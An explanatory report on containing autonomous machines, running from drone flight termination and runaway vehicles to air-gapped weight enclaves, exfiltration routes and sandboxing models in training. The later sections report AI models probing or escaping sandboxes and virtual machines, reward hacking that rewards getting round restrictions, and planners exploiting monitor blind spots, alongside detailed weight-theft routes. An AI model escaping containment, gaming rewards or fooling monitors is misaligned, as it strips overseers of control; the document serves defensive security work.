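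By default, the buffer is at least as wide as the operational volume is high. This 1:1 rule would give the aircraft in the example a buffer of 300 metres, slightly less than the 313 metres it travels when it falls and a tenth of the distance it can glide. The CAA acknowledges that the rule may not suit fixed-wing aircraft or drones with parachutes, and it may require a buffer based on the actual fall or glide. At the medium level and above, the operator must also show that no single failure can carry the drone beyond the buffer. Accepted ways to do this include an independent system that ends the flight as soon as the drone leaves the volume, a second flight control system that brings it down safely, a tether, and a monitor that ends the flight if a critical function such as navigation fails. The operator must also consider outside events, such as lightning or strong radio interference, that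 could disable two supposedly independent systems at once.

The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and its population helps to set the level of robustness. According to CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation*, the area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a top speed of 40 m/s, this is 7.2 kilometres. The limit keeps the paperwork manageable, but a drone with several hours of fuel can fly far beyond the adjacent area if every safeguard fails.

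Designers must also decide what a machine should do when it loses its radio link. The operator's station sends a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and the machine treats the link as lost if the signal stops for longer than a set time. It can then circle, return home, land where it is or shut down. A machine that returns home by the shortest route may fly over people the planned route avoided. The Range Commanders Council therefore asks ranges to check that any automatic "fly home" routine keeps a drone within its assigned airspace and over empty land. It also asks for a plan in case the drone leaves the airspace with nobody directing it.

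### Flight termination

A flight termination system is independent equipment that ends the flight of an aircraft or missile before it can leave the safe area. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) contains the current American rules. The Esrange Space Center in Sweden applies an earlier edition with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

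Usually, a safety officer on the ground follows the vehicle by radar or satellite navigation. If it heads for a protected area, the officer sends an "arm" command and then a "terminate" command. A receiver on board passes the second command to the devices that end the flight, bypassing the vehicle's main computer. These may be explosives that break open a missile's motor, or devices that shut off a drone's engine and force its control surfaces into a position in which it can't fly. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the termination. During that time, the example aircraft travels 10 metres.

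The Range Commanders Council requires termination to be irrevocable. The vehicle must lose all propulsion that could carry it to a protected area, and it must be unable to glide. An ordinary engine switch is therefore inadequate for a winged aircraft. The aircraft in the example would still escape containment by gliding 3 kilometres after the operator stopped the engine.

A termination system has to work at least 999 times in 1,000, with 95% confidence. To prove this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, and many of those tests would destroy the equipment. The Range Commanders Council instead treats the requirement as met if the design follows its rules and passes its component tests. The reliability is therefore a prediction based on good engineering practice, which is less certain than a measured failure rate.

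Many of those rules keep the system separate from the rest of the vehicle. It has its own power source, and no failure elsewhere in the vehicle may disable it. No single failure inside it may disable it either, so most active parts come in pairs, mounted apart so that one impact can't break both. If a drone's normal control link serves as a backup way to end the flight, the link can't override the independent system.

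Designers can add a fail-safe that ends the flight automatically if the termination system loses power or its command signal. This prevents a vehicle from flying on after losing its only means of termination, but it also means a brief radio fault can destroy a healthy aircraft. Engineers can reduce that risk by connecting two receivers so that neither acts unless both have detected a failure. The developer has to accept the remaining risk of losing the vehicle by mistake.

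The range decides when to end a flight. Its own safety staff operate the termination console during the countdown and flight, and the developer may not activate the system without their approval. This arrangement addresses a conflict of interest, since a developer who has spent years on a prototype will be tempted to give it a few more seconds to recover. The SL5 draft does not resolve the same kind of conflict for buildings, where the company's own security officer certifies the work.

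Some vehicles carry an automatic system that compares the vehicle's position and behaviour with limits loaded before the flight, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. The system needs at least two independent sources of position, and neither may drop out for more than three seconds. Independent reviewers check the software before the range approves it. The system may replace the human command link only if the range specifically approves this for that vehicle and mission.

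### Why the stop must be separate from the autonomy

If the navigation software places an autonomous vehicle 500 metres from its true position, a geofence that uses the same position can't be relied on to detect that the vehicle has left the range. Similarly, a stop command won't work if the vehicle's computer has to process it and that computer has frozen. Both are common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both the autonomy and its safeguard.

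Keeping the stop circuit separate from the autonomy software also makes testing easier. Autonomy software may contain millions of lines of code, and developers change it every week on an active programme. A stop circuit only has to stop the machine, so engineers can test nearly everything it does and then leave it alone. If the two shared a computer, any software update could affect the stop, and engineers would have to check it again each time.

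A separate termination system adds weight, which matters on a small drone, and is another part that can fail and bring the vehicle down. It also has little information about its surroundings, so it drops a failing aircraft wherever it happens to be, while an autopilot with a camera might steer it away from a road. The Range Commanders Council allows some sharing of components if the developer shows that reliability doesn't suffer. The sensible compromise is to let the autonomous software try to recover first, and have the separate system act if the vehicle reaches a boundary that leaves enough room for the fall.

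### Vehicles, boats and robots

Ground vehicles use a simpler version of the same idea. For its desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, the US defence research agency DARPA required each vehicle to carry a radio emergency stop that let officials pause or disable it. A good design holds the brakes off only while it receives a valid signal, so a broken radio or a flat battery stops the vehicle. Stopping is usually safe on an empty range because the vehicle stays where it is, although a steep slope may require brakes that hold without power.

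Boats have no brakes, so a boat coasts and then drifts after its engine is cut. In a current of 1 metre per second, it drifts 3.6 kilometres in an hour, and it becomes an obstacle to other vessels. The cleared area of water therefore has to be large enough to contain the boat until a recovery crew reaches it.

Indoors, teams can use physical barriers. The net at the Fukushima field contains drones, and factories put large robot arms in fenced cells whose gates stop the robot when opened. The main international standard for these robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot and its second part covers the cell. An operator programming the robot inside the fence can move it at no more than 250 millimetres per second, which leaves time to step away. The emergency stop must cut power to the motors, either immediately or after a controlled stop, so that the control software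 can't restart the movement on its own.

A light beam used instead of a fence must be far enough from the robot that the robot can stop before a person who breaks the beam reaches it. The standard ISO 13855 assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so if the robot needs half a second to stop, the beam has to be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. This calculation works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor. A robot that walks or drives can leave its cell, so a laboratory testing one also needs a barrier that can withstand its weight and speed, and a way to stop it by radio.

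A tether is one of the few safeguards that works without electronics, but it can break. In October 2015 a large Army radar airship broke loose from its mooring at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It drifted into Pennsylvania, well over 100 kilometres away, trailing about 2 kilometres of cable that brought down power lines and cut off electricity to more than 20,000 customers. It came down by itself in the countryside, where police shot holes in it to release the remaining gas. Congress later cut most of the programme's funding. The airship had a device that should have deflated it automatically, but according to the Los Angeles Times's account of the military inquiry, nobody had installed the device's backup batteries. The loss-of-power fail-safe in the American termination rules protects against this type of mistake, since the system acts when its battery fails.

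### Machines that got away

In August 1956 the US Navy lost control of a pilotless Hellcat, a wartime fighter converted into a target drone, after it took off from Point Mugu in California. The drone turned towards Los Angeles, and two Air Force jets fired 208 rockets at it. All of them missed, and the rockets started fires on the ground. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale. Under today's rules from the Range Commanders Council, a crewed aircraft converted into a target needs at least one independent way to end its flight.

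The Navy had another runaway in August 2010, when operators lost their link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a robot helicopter on a test flight from southern Maryland. The aircraft should have followed its programmed route back to the airfield. Instead it flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. The New York Times reported that operators regained control from another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault and grounded its six Fire Scouts while engineers worked on a fix. Designers had planned for a lost link, but the safeguard relied on software aboard the aircraft, which failed.

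The longest of these escapes began on 31 January 2017, when soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, for a training flight. They lost contact with it, and the Army searched southern Arizona, assuming it had crashed nearby. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres away. The Shadow's control link normally works to about 125 kilometres, so nobody at the launch site could have controlled it for most of the flight. The Army opened an investigation, but early news reports gave no cause beyond the lost link.

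This case shows the danger of relying on calculations that stop a few kilometres from the boundary. SORA's adjacent area for a drone of this speed would extend about 10 kilometres, a hundredth of the distance it flew. The searchers were looking in the wrong state, which shows how little tracking the Army had once the link failed. A small locator with its own battery and satellite connection would have shown them where to look, though it would not have stopped the drone.

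Two accidents with drone boats off California in 2025 were failures of control within a test area. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a Navy test in July because of a software fault. While officials were trying to fix it, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water. A source told Reuters that software failures and human error had contributed to both accidents, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. After the July collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

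Both boats endangered people without going far, so a range that checks only whether a machine crosses the outer boundary would miss both accidents. Crews working close to autonomous machines need their own exclusion distances, and a machine under tow should have its engine disabled by a switch that its software can't control.

In June 2002 a small robot called Gaak left its pen at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, after a researcher had left it unattended for about 15 minutes. A visitor nearly ran over it in the car park. News reports presented the incident as a bid for freedom. The well-known story is hard to assess because the people telling it had a public show to promote, in which robots learned to hunt each other. An unattended moving robot will eventually get through a gap in a weak fence, whether or not it is trying to escape.

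In June 2016 the Russian company Promobot said that one of its robots had got out of a test area in Perm because an engineer forgot to close a gate. The robot travelled about 50 metres to a road, where its battery ran out and it held up traffic. The company later said that it had tried to leave again and that they might have to dismantle the robot. The story was good publicity for a young company selling robots for public places, and some journalists suspected a stunt.

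Lost links, faulty software, missing batteries, open gates and operator mistakes caused these incidents, and none of the accounts contains good evidence that a machine chose to escape. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its operator for stopping it from destroying targets. Within days he explained that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had only discussed the scenario as a thought experiment and had never run the simulation.

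Most of the vehicles in this record followed fixed routines and could not form plans their designers had not written. The record is good evidence about ordinary faults, which remain the most likely cause of an escape, but it contains almost no experience with machines that make their own plans, so it does not rule out a machine leaving on purpose.

### When a learned model plans the route

Engineers can list most of the ways in which a conventional autopilot, which follows waypoints, might fail. A learned model chooses a route from patterns it picked up in training, so its developers can't predict every situation in which it will choose badly. The Range Commanders Council already has a category for hazards that come from lack of knowledge about a new vehicle, and learned models make that category much larger. For these hazards, the team can plan for the possible outcomes, change or drop the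 test, or ask the commander to accept a specific risk.

The cleared area has to depend on what the machine can physically do. Engineers can study the likely departures of a vehicle from a fixed route, but if a vehicle makes its own plans, they should assume that it may turn towards the nearest people at full speed, and check that the stop would still work in time. This may require more land or a lower speed limit. A mechanical limit on speed is more reliable than an instruction to the model.

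A record of safe flights is also weaker evidence once developers retrain the model, because training can change its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. An independent termination system keeps its approval as long as the retraining doesn't change the system's hardware or flight conditions. This is a strong practical reason to keep it separate from the model, since developers can then update the model often without having to prove the whole safety system again.

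At the medium and high levels, the CAA requires any software whose errors could directly take a drone beyond its ground risk buffer to be developed to an acceptable standard. It is very difficult to show that a large neural network meets such a standard. The developer can avoid much of that work by putting a simple, separate monitor between the model and the boundary. The model's plans are unrestricted inside the volume, and the monitor ends the flight if the drone is about to leave.

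A monitor needs accurate information to work reliably. If developers train a planner by trial and error and reward it for finishing quickly, it may learn to travel very close to the boundary, which leads to more terminations and leaves less room for error. It might also learn to take routes where the monitor receives poor position data, simply because those routes scored well in training. The monitor should therefore have its own sensors, and the planner should have no way to change the monitor's settings or block its signals. Before running the planner on the range, testers can look for weak spots by having it try to cross the boundary in simulation.

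Robots that take instructions in ordinary language, like those at Graces Quarters, create another difficulty because their language models may act on a bystander's remark or the text on a sign. A conventional control link accepts a short list of commands and can check who sent them, but with these robots the range can't treat the operator's radio as the only source of commands. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors still works regardless of the model's inputs or outputs, but it stops only the robot's physical movement. If the model can also send data over a network, a cleared area and a termination system won't contain its activity on that network.

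## Isolated networks and the protection of model weights

A model that can send data over a network needs a boundary in the network itself. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026, which also covers buildings and staff, contains the most detailed public design for such a boundary. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research. They expect a model at that stage to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so the laboratory has less reason to keep it online.

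### From the outer network to the weight enclave

The outermost rule bars any connection between the protected network, called the SL5 network, and external networks. RAND's 2024 scale made an exception for models in production use, but the draft makes none. A laboratory that sells access to a model over the internet would therefore have to run that model outside the SL5 network, with weaker protection.

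Traffic between the SL5 network's sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, following the US National Security Agency (NSA) practice known as the Rule of Two. A spy who knows a flaw in one maker's device still can't read the traffic, because the other device has encrypted it too. Both devices need at least Level 3 certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment. Government contractors can get devices that meet a stricter NSA standard, and these may be preferable.

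Both encryptors could still fail from a common cause, such as a faulty software library that both makers use or a single administrator who controls the keys to both. The devices should also block the link when they fail, but the draft does not specify how to provide backups for them. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryptors.

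The weight enclaves are inside the SL5 network. Training a model, running it and studying its internals all require direct access to the weights, so they happen inside an enclave. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The processors check the signature and won't run a program that someone has altered since it was signed. Nobody may write or edit code interactively inside the enclave. If a training run fails, an engineer has to write a diagnostic program outside, get it tested and signed, and then send it in, instead of looking for the cause from a command line. The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 network, where AI models may write and run their own experiments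 on restricted machines. This division is sensible because automated research involves running a lot of untested code, and much of it doesn't need the most valuable weights.

A signature proves who approved a program, but not that the program is harmless. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, cites a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components PyTorch relies on. A laboratory that signed the affected version without a careful review would have run the attackers' code as trusted software.

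### The cap on outgoing data

An enclave has to send out some data, or nobody could use the model. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) why limiting the amount helps. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever the method of attack.

The SL5 draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to change a limit set in software, but not one built into a physical device. Under the draft, each laboratory chooses its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

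The time a thief would need to copy a model is the model's size divided by the speed of the link. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, is 8 × 10¹² bits. The last two columns of the table show the effect of compression.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the full model | Compressed 8 times | Compressed 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
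| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 3.2 years | 6 months |

A slow theft also gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the effect by assuming a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is p, the thief's chance of finishing undetected after T days is:

P(undetected) = (1 − p)ᵀ

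Brown and colleagues set p, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1%. A thief copying the full example model would then have a 91% chance of success at 1 Mbit/s, but only about one in 10,000 at 10 kbit/s. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the chance of success at 1 Mbit/s would fall to 39%. The daily figure is a guess, and a real thief who sends more data is probably easier to detect. But the formula does show that a moderate bandwidth cap gives little protection unless someone also monitors the traffic.

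The cap must still leave room for useful work. Uncompressed text takes about 17 bits per token, so a 10 kbit/s link carries nearly 600 tokens a second, enough for about a dozen sessions at 50 tokens a second each. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed chat text to about a tenth of that size, which would allow about 120 sessions. This might suit a small research team, but not a public service. Brown and colleagues assume that a large service has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day, three times the size of the example model. A thief could use only a fraction of this traffic without being noticed, but a cap high enough for the service can't by itself prevent theft of the weights. Adding an image and half an hour each of voice and video per user would multiply the traffic nearly 40,000 times.

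A laboratory can set a tighter cap on outgoing data if less of it has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combining results before they leave the enclave. The model could also send only the plan of an experiment to less capable models outside, which would carry it out.

Rinberg and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with two of Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku, the smaller one, tried a problem, asked the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revised it, so only ten bits had to pass from Opus to Haiku. On problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve, this recovered 23% to 72% of the answers on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. However, Haiku often did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert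 questions, it recovered 6.5% of the answers alone and 7.9% with help from Opus. Opus also had the correct answers in the main test, which it wouldn't have in real use. The results are therefore weak evidence that ten bits can convey much of a strong model's ability.

### Ways around the cap

Compressing the weights would shorten every copying time in the table. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. They start from weights stored at two bytes each, so the equivalent for the one-byte example is 8 to 50. They ran full performance tests only on small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the upper figure is speculative for a frontier model. A cautious designer might still plan for fiftyfold compression. Keeping the copying time at 25 years would then require a cap of 200 bits per second, or about 12 tokens a second of uncompressed text,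 which is too slow for even one of the sessions above.

Partial copies are harder to assess. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete model is worth far less than a complete one, which is reasonable if the thief has only a random tenth of the weights. A thief who already has an earlier version may need only the changes, and these could fit in a smaller file. Thieves can also copy the weights in parts over months, so an alarm that reacts only to unusually heavy traffic could miss the theft.

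Every route out of the network needs its own limit, and the limits add up. Ten exits capped at 10 kbit/s each would let the full model out in 2.5 years, instead of 25 years through one. Designers can easily overlook the network that administrators use for repairs. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside each server that lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and normally has its own network, so a cap on the main connection doesn't limit traffic through it.

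A thief can also carry the weights out. The example model is one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Carrying that drive out of the building in an hour moves data at an average of 2.2 Gbit/s. The SL5 draft relies on carried disks for transfers too large for the cap, so disks holding weights will sometimes leave an enclave legitimately. The draft requires encryption and physical safeguards for those disks, but anyone who gets both a disk and its key has the model.

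In a distillation attack, the thief collects a model's answers and uses them to train an imitation, without copying any weights. Since the answers are the enclave's legitimate output, a cap on output only limits how many the thief can collect. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators log queries and answers to detect these attacks.

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to model weights that might help defenders. They trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised a thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. They also tried rearranging the weights at intervals so that stolen pieces wouldn't fit together, but an attacker could at least partly undo this. The most promising measure was a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was made. It survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark can help investigators trace a leak only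 after the model has been stolen.

### Running a finished model, and training a new one

A site that only runs finished models, which the industry calls "inference", is much easier to isolate than one that trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a site, designed to meet SL5. The site would divide its systems into strict partitions and use data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Formally verified protocols would control exchanges between partitions.

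A typical data diode has a light source on one side, a light sensor on the other and a fibre between them. Malicious software can't send data backwards, because the hardware has no way to do it. Ordinary network software waits for the receiver to confirm each delivery. A diode makes this impossible, so the sender has to repeat the data or add extra information that lets the receiver correct errors.

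An inference site needs a path in for questions and another out for answers. A data diode on the inbound path prevents weights from leaving that way. A diode on the outbound path would let weights through as easily as answers, so the operators also need to limit how much data leaves and check what it contains. With a diode on each path, they can check the two directions separately.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, is practical only for fairly simple systems such as NASA's Safeguard geofence. This is one reason RAND emphasizes minimal features built for a single purpose. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so it gives no assurance about radio signals from the power supply if the specification doesn't mention them.

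In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. It now thinks an inference centre at that level can be built with proven technology. Much of the change is probably due to the narrower task of securing only inference. RAND acknowledges that the design is unsuitable for general use because it limits connections, fixes the software and restricts physical access. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design and prototypes. The claim that the design can withstand the most capable states will remain untested until someone builds a prototype and attacks it.

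In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, also recommends starting with inference. He writes that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes small government pilots that would run models but not do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A pilot site could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developers realised only after training that it needed this level of protection.

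Operators of an inference site can load the weights once, approve a small set of programs and leave both alone for months. During training, engineers change the code often and bring in huge amounts of data. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a weeks-long training run. If a repair in an SL5 enclave needs new code, engineers have to get it tested and signed while thousands of processors may be idle.

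The cap also makes it very difficult to spread training over several sites. After each step, processors exchange results that contain one number for every weight. At one byte per number, a full exchange for the example model is 8 × 10¹² bits, the same size as the model, so a cap that prevents the weights from leaving also blocks the exchange. Microsoft's joint training in Wisconsin and Atlanta would be impossible under the draft. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead train separately and exchange results once a day on encrypted disks, but they accept that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. If so, a laboratory would have to find enough land and electricity for the whole training run at one site.

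### What an air gap leaves open

Even a disconnected network needs new data and software, and people often bring them in on removable media. In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that a foreign intelligence service had got malicious software into classified military networks in 2008, through an infected flash drive that someone plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Stuxnet worm, also discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Investigators believe it got in on a removable drive. Its makers had built its instructions into it, so it could run without a connection to them. An air gap that makes theft difficult may therefore give much less protection against sabotage.

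Operators who install every update quickly have less time to check each one for hidden attacks, but waiting leaves known flaws open for longer. The staging area in the SL5 draft helps only if someone recognises the attack.

Maintenance staff bring in tools and spare parts, and take out broken equipment. A failed disk may still hold readable data, so a secure site should destroy it or make sure its contents are encrypted. New parts also contain firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because malicious firmware can survive when staff wipe a computer, reinstall its operating system or replace its disk. An attacker who reaches the firmware of a management controller may also be able to alter the server's startup settings.

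Computers give off heat, sound and radio waves, and malicious software can vary these emissions to send a message to a nearby receiver. Researchers have demonstrated many such channels in laboratories. The transmission speeds listed in academic surveys of these experiments vary widely by medium.

| Medium | Typical speed in experiments | Time for the full example model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A few bits per hour | More than 100 million years at 8 bits per hour |
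| Sound | Up to a few hundred bits per second | About 2,500 years at 100 bits per second |
| Radio | Up to a few thousand bits per second | About 250 years at 1,000 bits per second |

An isolated computer can leak data through heat at 8 bits per hour or through sound at 100 bits per second. These speeds are too low to steal a frontier model but high enough to steal an encryption key. A 256-bit key takes 32 hours by heat and less than three seconds by sound. If attackers have already stolen an encrypted disk, the key may be all they still need. To get it this way, they must first put malicious software on the isolated computer and place a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.

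Most of the experiments used ordinary office computers. Racks of AI processors use far more power and may give off stronger signals. A few specialised radio experiments have also reported more than 100 kbit/s at short range. At 100 kbit/s, the example model would take 2.5 years to transmit. These risks are a good reason to shield the racks, as the SL5 draft requires.

### What AI chips cannot yet do

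Model weights can stay encrypted on disks and network links, but today's processors have to decrypt them for calculations. Confidential computing protects them at this stage by running the calculations in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read. The security company Irregular explains that the hardware can also provide attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which code is running. A model's owner can check this evidence before sending the weights.

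The SL5 draft requires AI chips to protect weights even after an attacker has taken control of the server around them. The chip itself should control which parts of its memory the server can read, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering. Current chips do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protection may also be able to reach the AI chip. Commercial suppliers also generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, which is a serious gap for a site that expects a foreign state to bribe its technicians.

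Another gap allows what the draft calls a composition attack, in which an attacker who controls the server runs approved operations in an unapproved order. Each operation is harmless by itself, but together they leak data. One proposed defence is a chip that accepts only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The other is to combine many small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of those blocks can leak data. This doesn't require a new chip, but it could make the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these approaches are feasible for normal AI work.

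Chip designers have to include most of these protections before manufacture, and the work takes years, so a laboratory that wants SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029 has to persuade its suppliers well in advance.

### NIST's gap analysis

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. It covers only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to related work.

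Guo and Tomlinson find that supercomputers and AI data centres differ most in outside access. A supercomputer serves a limited group of scientists, whereas an AI data centre may answer requests from the public, fetch outside data while it works and share results with other systems. All of this passes through the data centre's access zone, where a gateway receives requests and sends them to the right servers. The gateway can filter harmful requests and record answers, but it is also an obvious target. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security centres can limit the speed of incoming and outgoing data, but, like the SL5 draft, they give no figure for the limit.

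The computing environment also creates new risks. Chips shared by several customers can expose data if operators don't clear the memory between jobs. Researchers have shown that attackers can corrupt a graphics processor's memory and make a model much less accurate. Some defective chips pass factory tests and then produce wrong results without warning. Frequent failures also make attacks harder to detect, because an operator who sees faults every hour may mistake sabotage for another breakdown. Training across several data centres sends data over long links, where attackers could intercept it.

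To reduce these risks, the draft recommends checking every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network. It also recommends hardware-based checks of startup software and human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. These principles are sound, but a laboratory would need more detail to implement them. Guo and Tomlinson present the draft as groundwork for future guidelines.

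The SL5 draft counts AI agents as potential insiders. A cap on outgoing data limits how much an agent can send, but a few hundred bytes are enough for a harmful command to another computer. Preventing such commands depends on which connections and tools the agent's sandbox allows.

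## Confining a model during training and testing

The demands on a sandbox are greatest while the model inside it is still in training. By the time a company sells a model, its staff have observed its behavior and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Partway through training, they have finished neither job, but the model already has to run programs and use tools because that is how it learns to work as an agent.

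The usual method is reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and software scores its attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in high-scoring attempts. The model makes far more attempts than people could read, and if one scores well because the model got round a restriction, training strengthens that behaviour too. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without achieving what they intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warns that reward hacking and unauthorised access will become more serious risks as models gain the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

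In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a limit of their sandbox. A newer model, which could work on a task for a long time, often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. One example came from a public benchmark in which the model has to train a small language model, a task unrelated to hacking. A laboratory therefore can't reserve its strong sandboxes for tests that look dangerous.

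Tests of dangerous skills also take away the protection of the model's own refusals. A model that refuses to attack computers will decline a hacking test, and the testers will learn only that it refuses. They need to know what it could do if it tried, partly because anyone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models that escaped in July 2026 were running "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". During such a test, only the sandbox and the people monitoring it keep a model capable of attacking computers from reaching the internet.

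According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model will behave as intended. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and the controls in the surrounding system.

### Sandbox, virtual machine and perimeter

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. A sandbox restricts these requests, so that a program can read one folder but not another, or can't use the network at all.

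How tightly to confine a model depends on the work. The default sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the agent change files in the user's project but turns off network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the tradeoffs. Without a network, the agent can't upload private data, but it also can't download a software library it needs. OpenAI left most other files on the computer readable because programming tools use files from all over the machine, and it accepts that some of those files may contain access keys.

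Those concessions suit a finished product on a customer's laptop. For models in training, OpenAI puts the sandbox inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a whole computer. The model's programs run on their own operating system and don't deal directly with the real machine's kernel. Without virtual machines, sandboxes on the same computer usually share one kernel, so a single flaw in it can compromise all of them. The Linux kernel accepts several hundred kinds of request, and the code that handles any of them may contain a mistake. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can accept far fewer.

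Virtual machines have flaws too. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted a tester who had suspected that the model GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape an ordinary virtual machine, and who had no doubt after seeing how often it succeeded. The tester blamed the amount of code exposed to the agent, since even a harmless feature like a display gives it more to attack. The remedy is to remove every emulated device that the task doesn't need. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI uses lightweight virtual machines with restricted containers (a kind of sandbox), identity checks, traffic filters and a segmented network.

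The outermost layer is a set of network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A model that got out of its virtual machine would be on a computer with no route to the outside. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised program or supporting service can't by itself give access to the internet or to another internal network. Drone regulators and missile ranges similarly require that no single failure can carry a vehicle out of the safe area. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that an account holds even when it isn't using them.

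OpenAI now requires more of a boundary than most software designers do. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company's rule that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". Most sandboxes only have to contain buggy programs or known malware, which do not study the boundary and adapt. OpenAI admitted in August that the containment work had caused great cost and delay to its research. It applied the strictest rules to its model Astra and to all cyber-related work, and staff had yet to move many of those jobs to the new environment.

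### An offline copy of the web

Agents that will search the web on customers' behalf have to practise searching. For this training, OpenAI has replaced the live internet with what it calls an "offline world", a very large collection of web pages that it has saved and indexed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes the arrangement. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents keep their browsers, coding tools and tools for operating a computer, but these connect only to the stored material. An agent may communicate only with other agents it is authorised to contact. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still need it.

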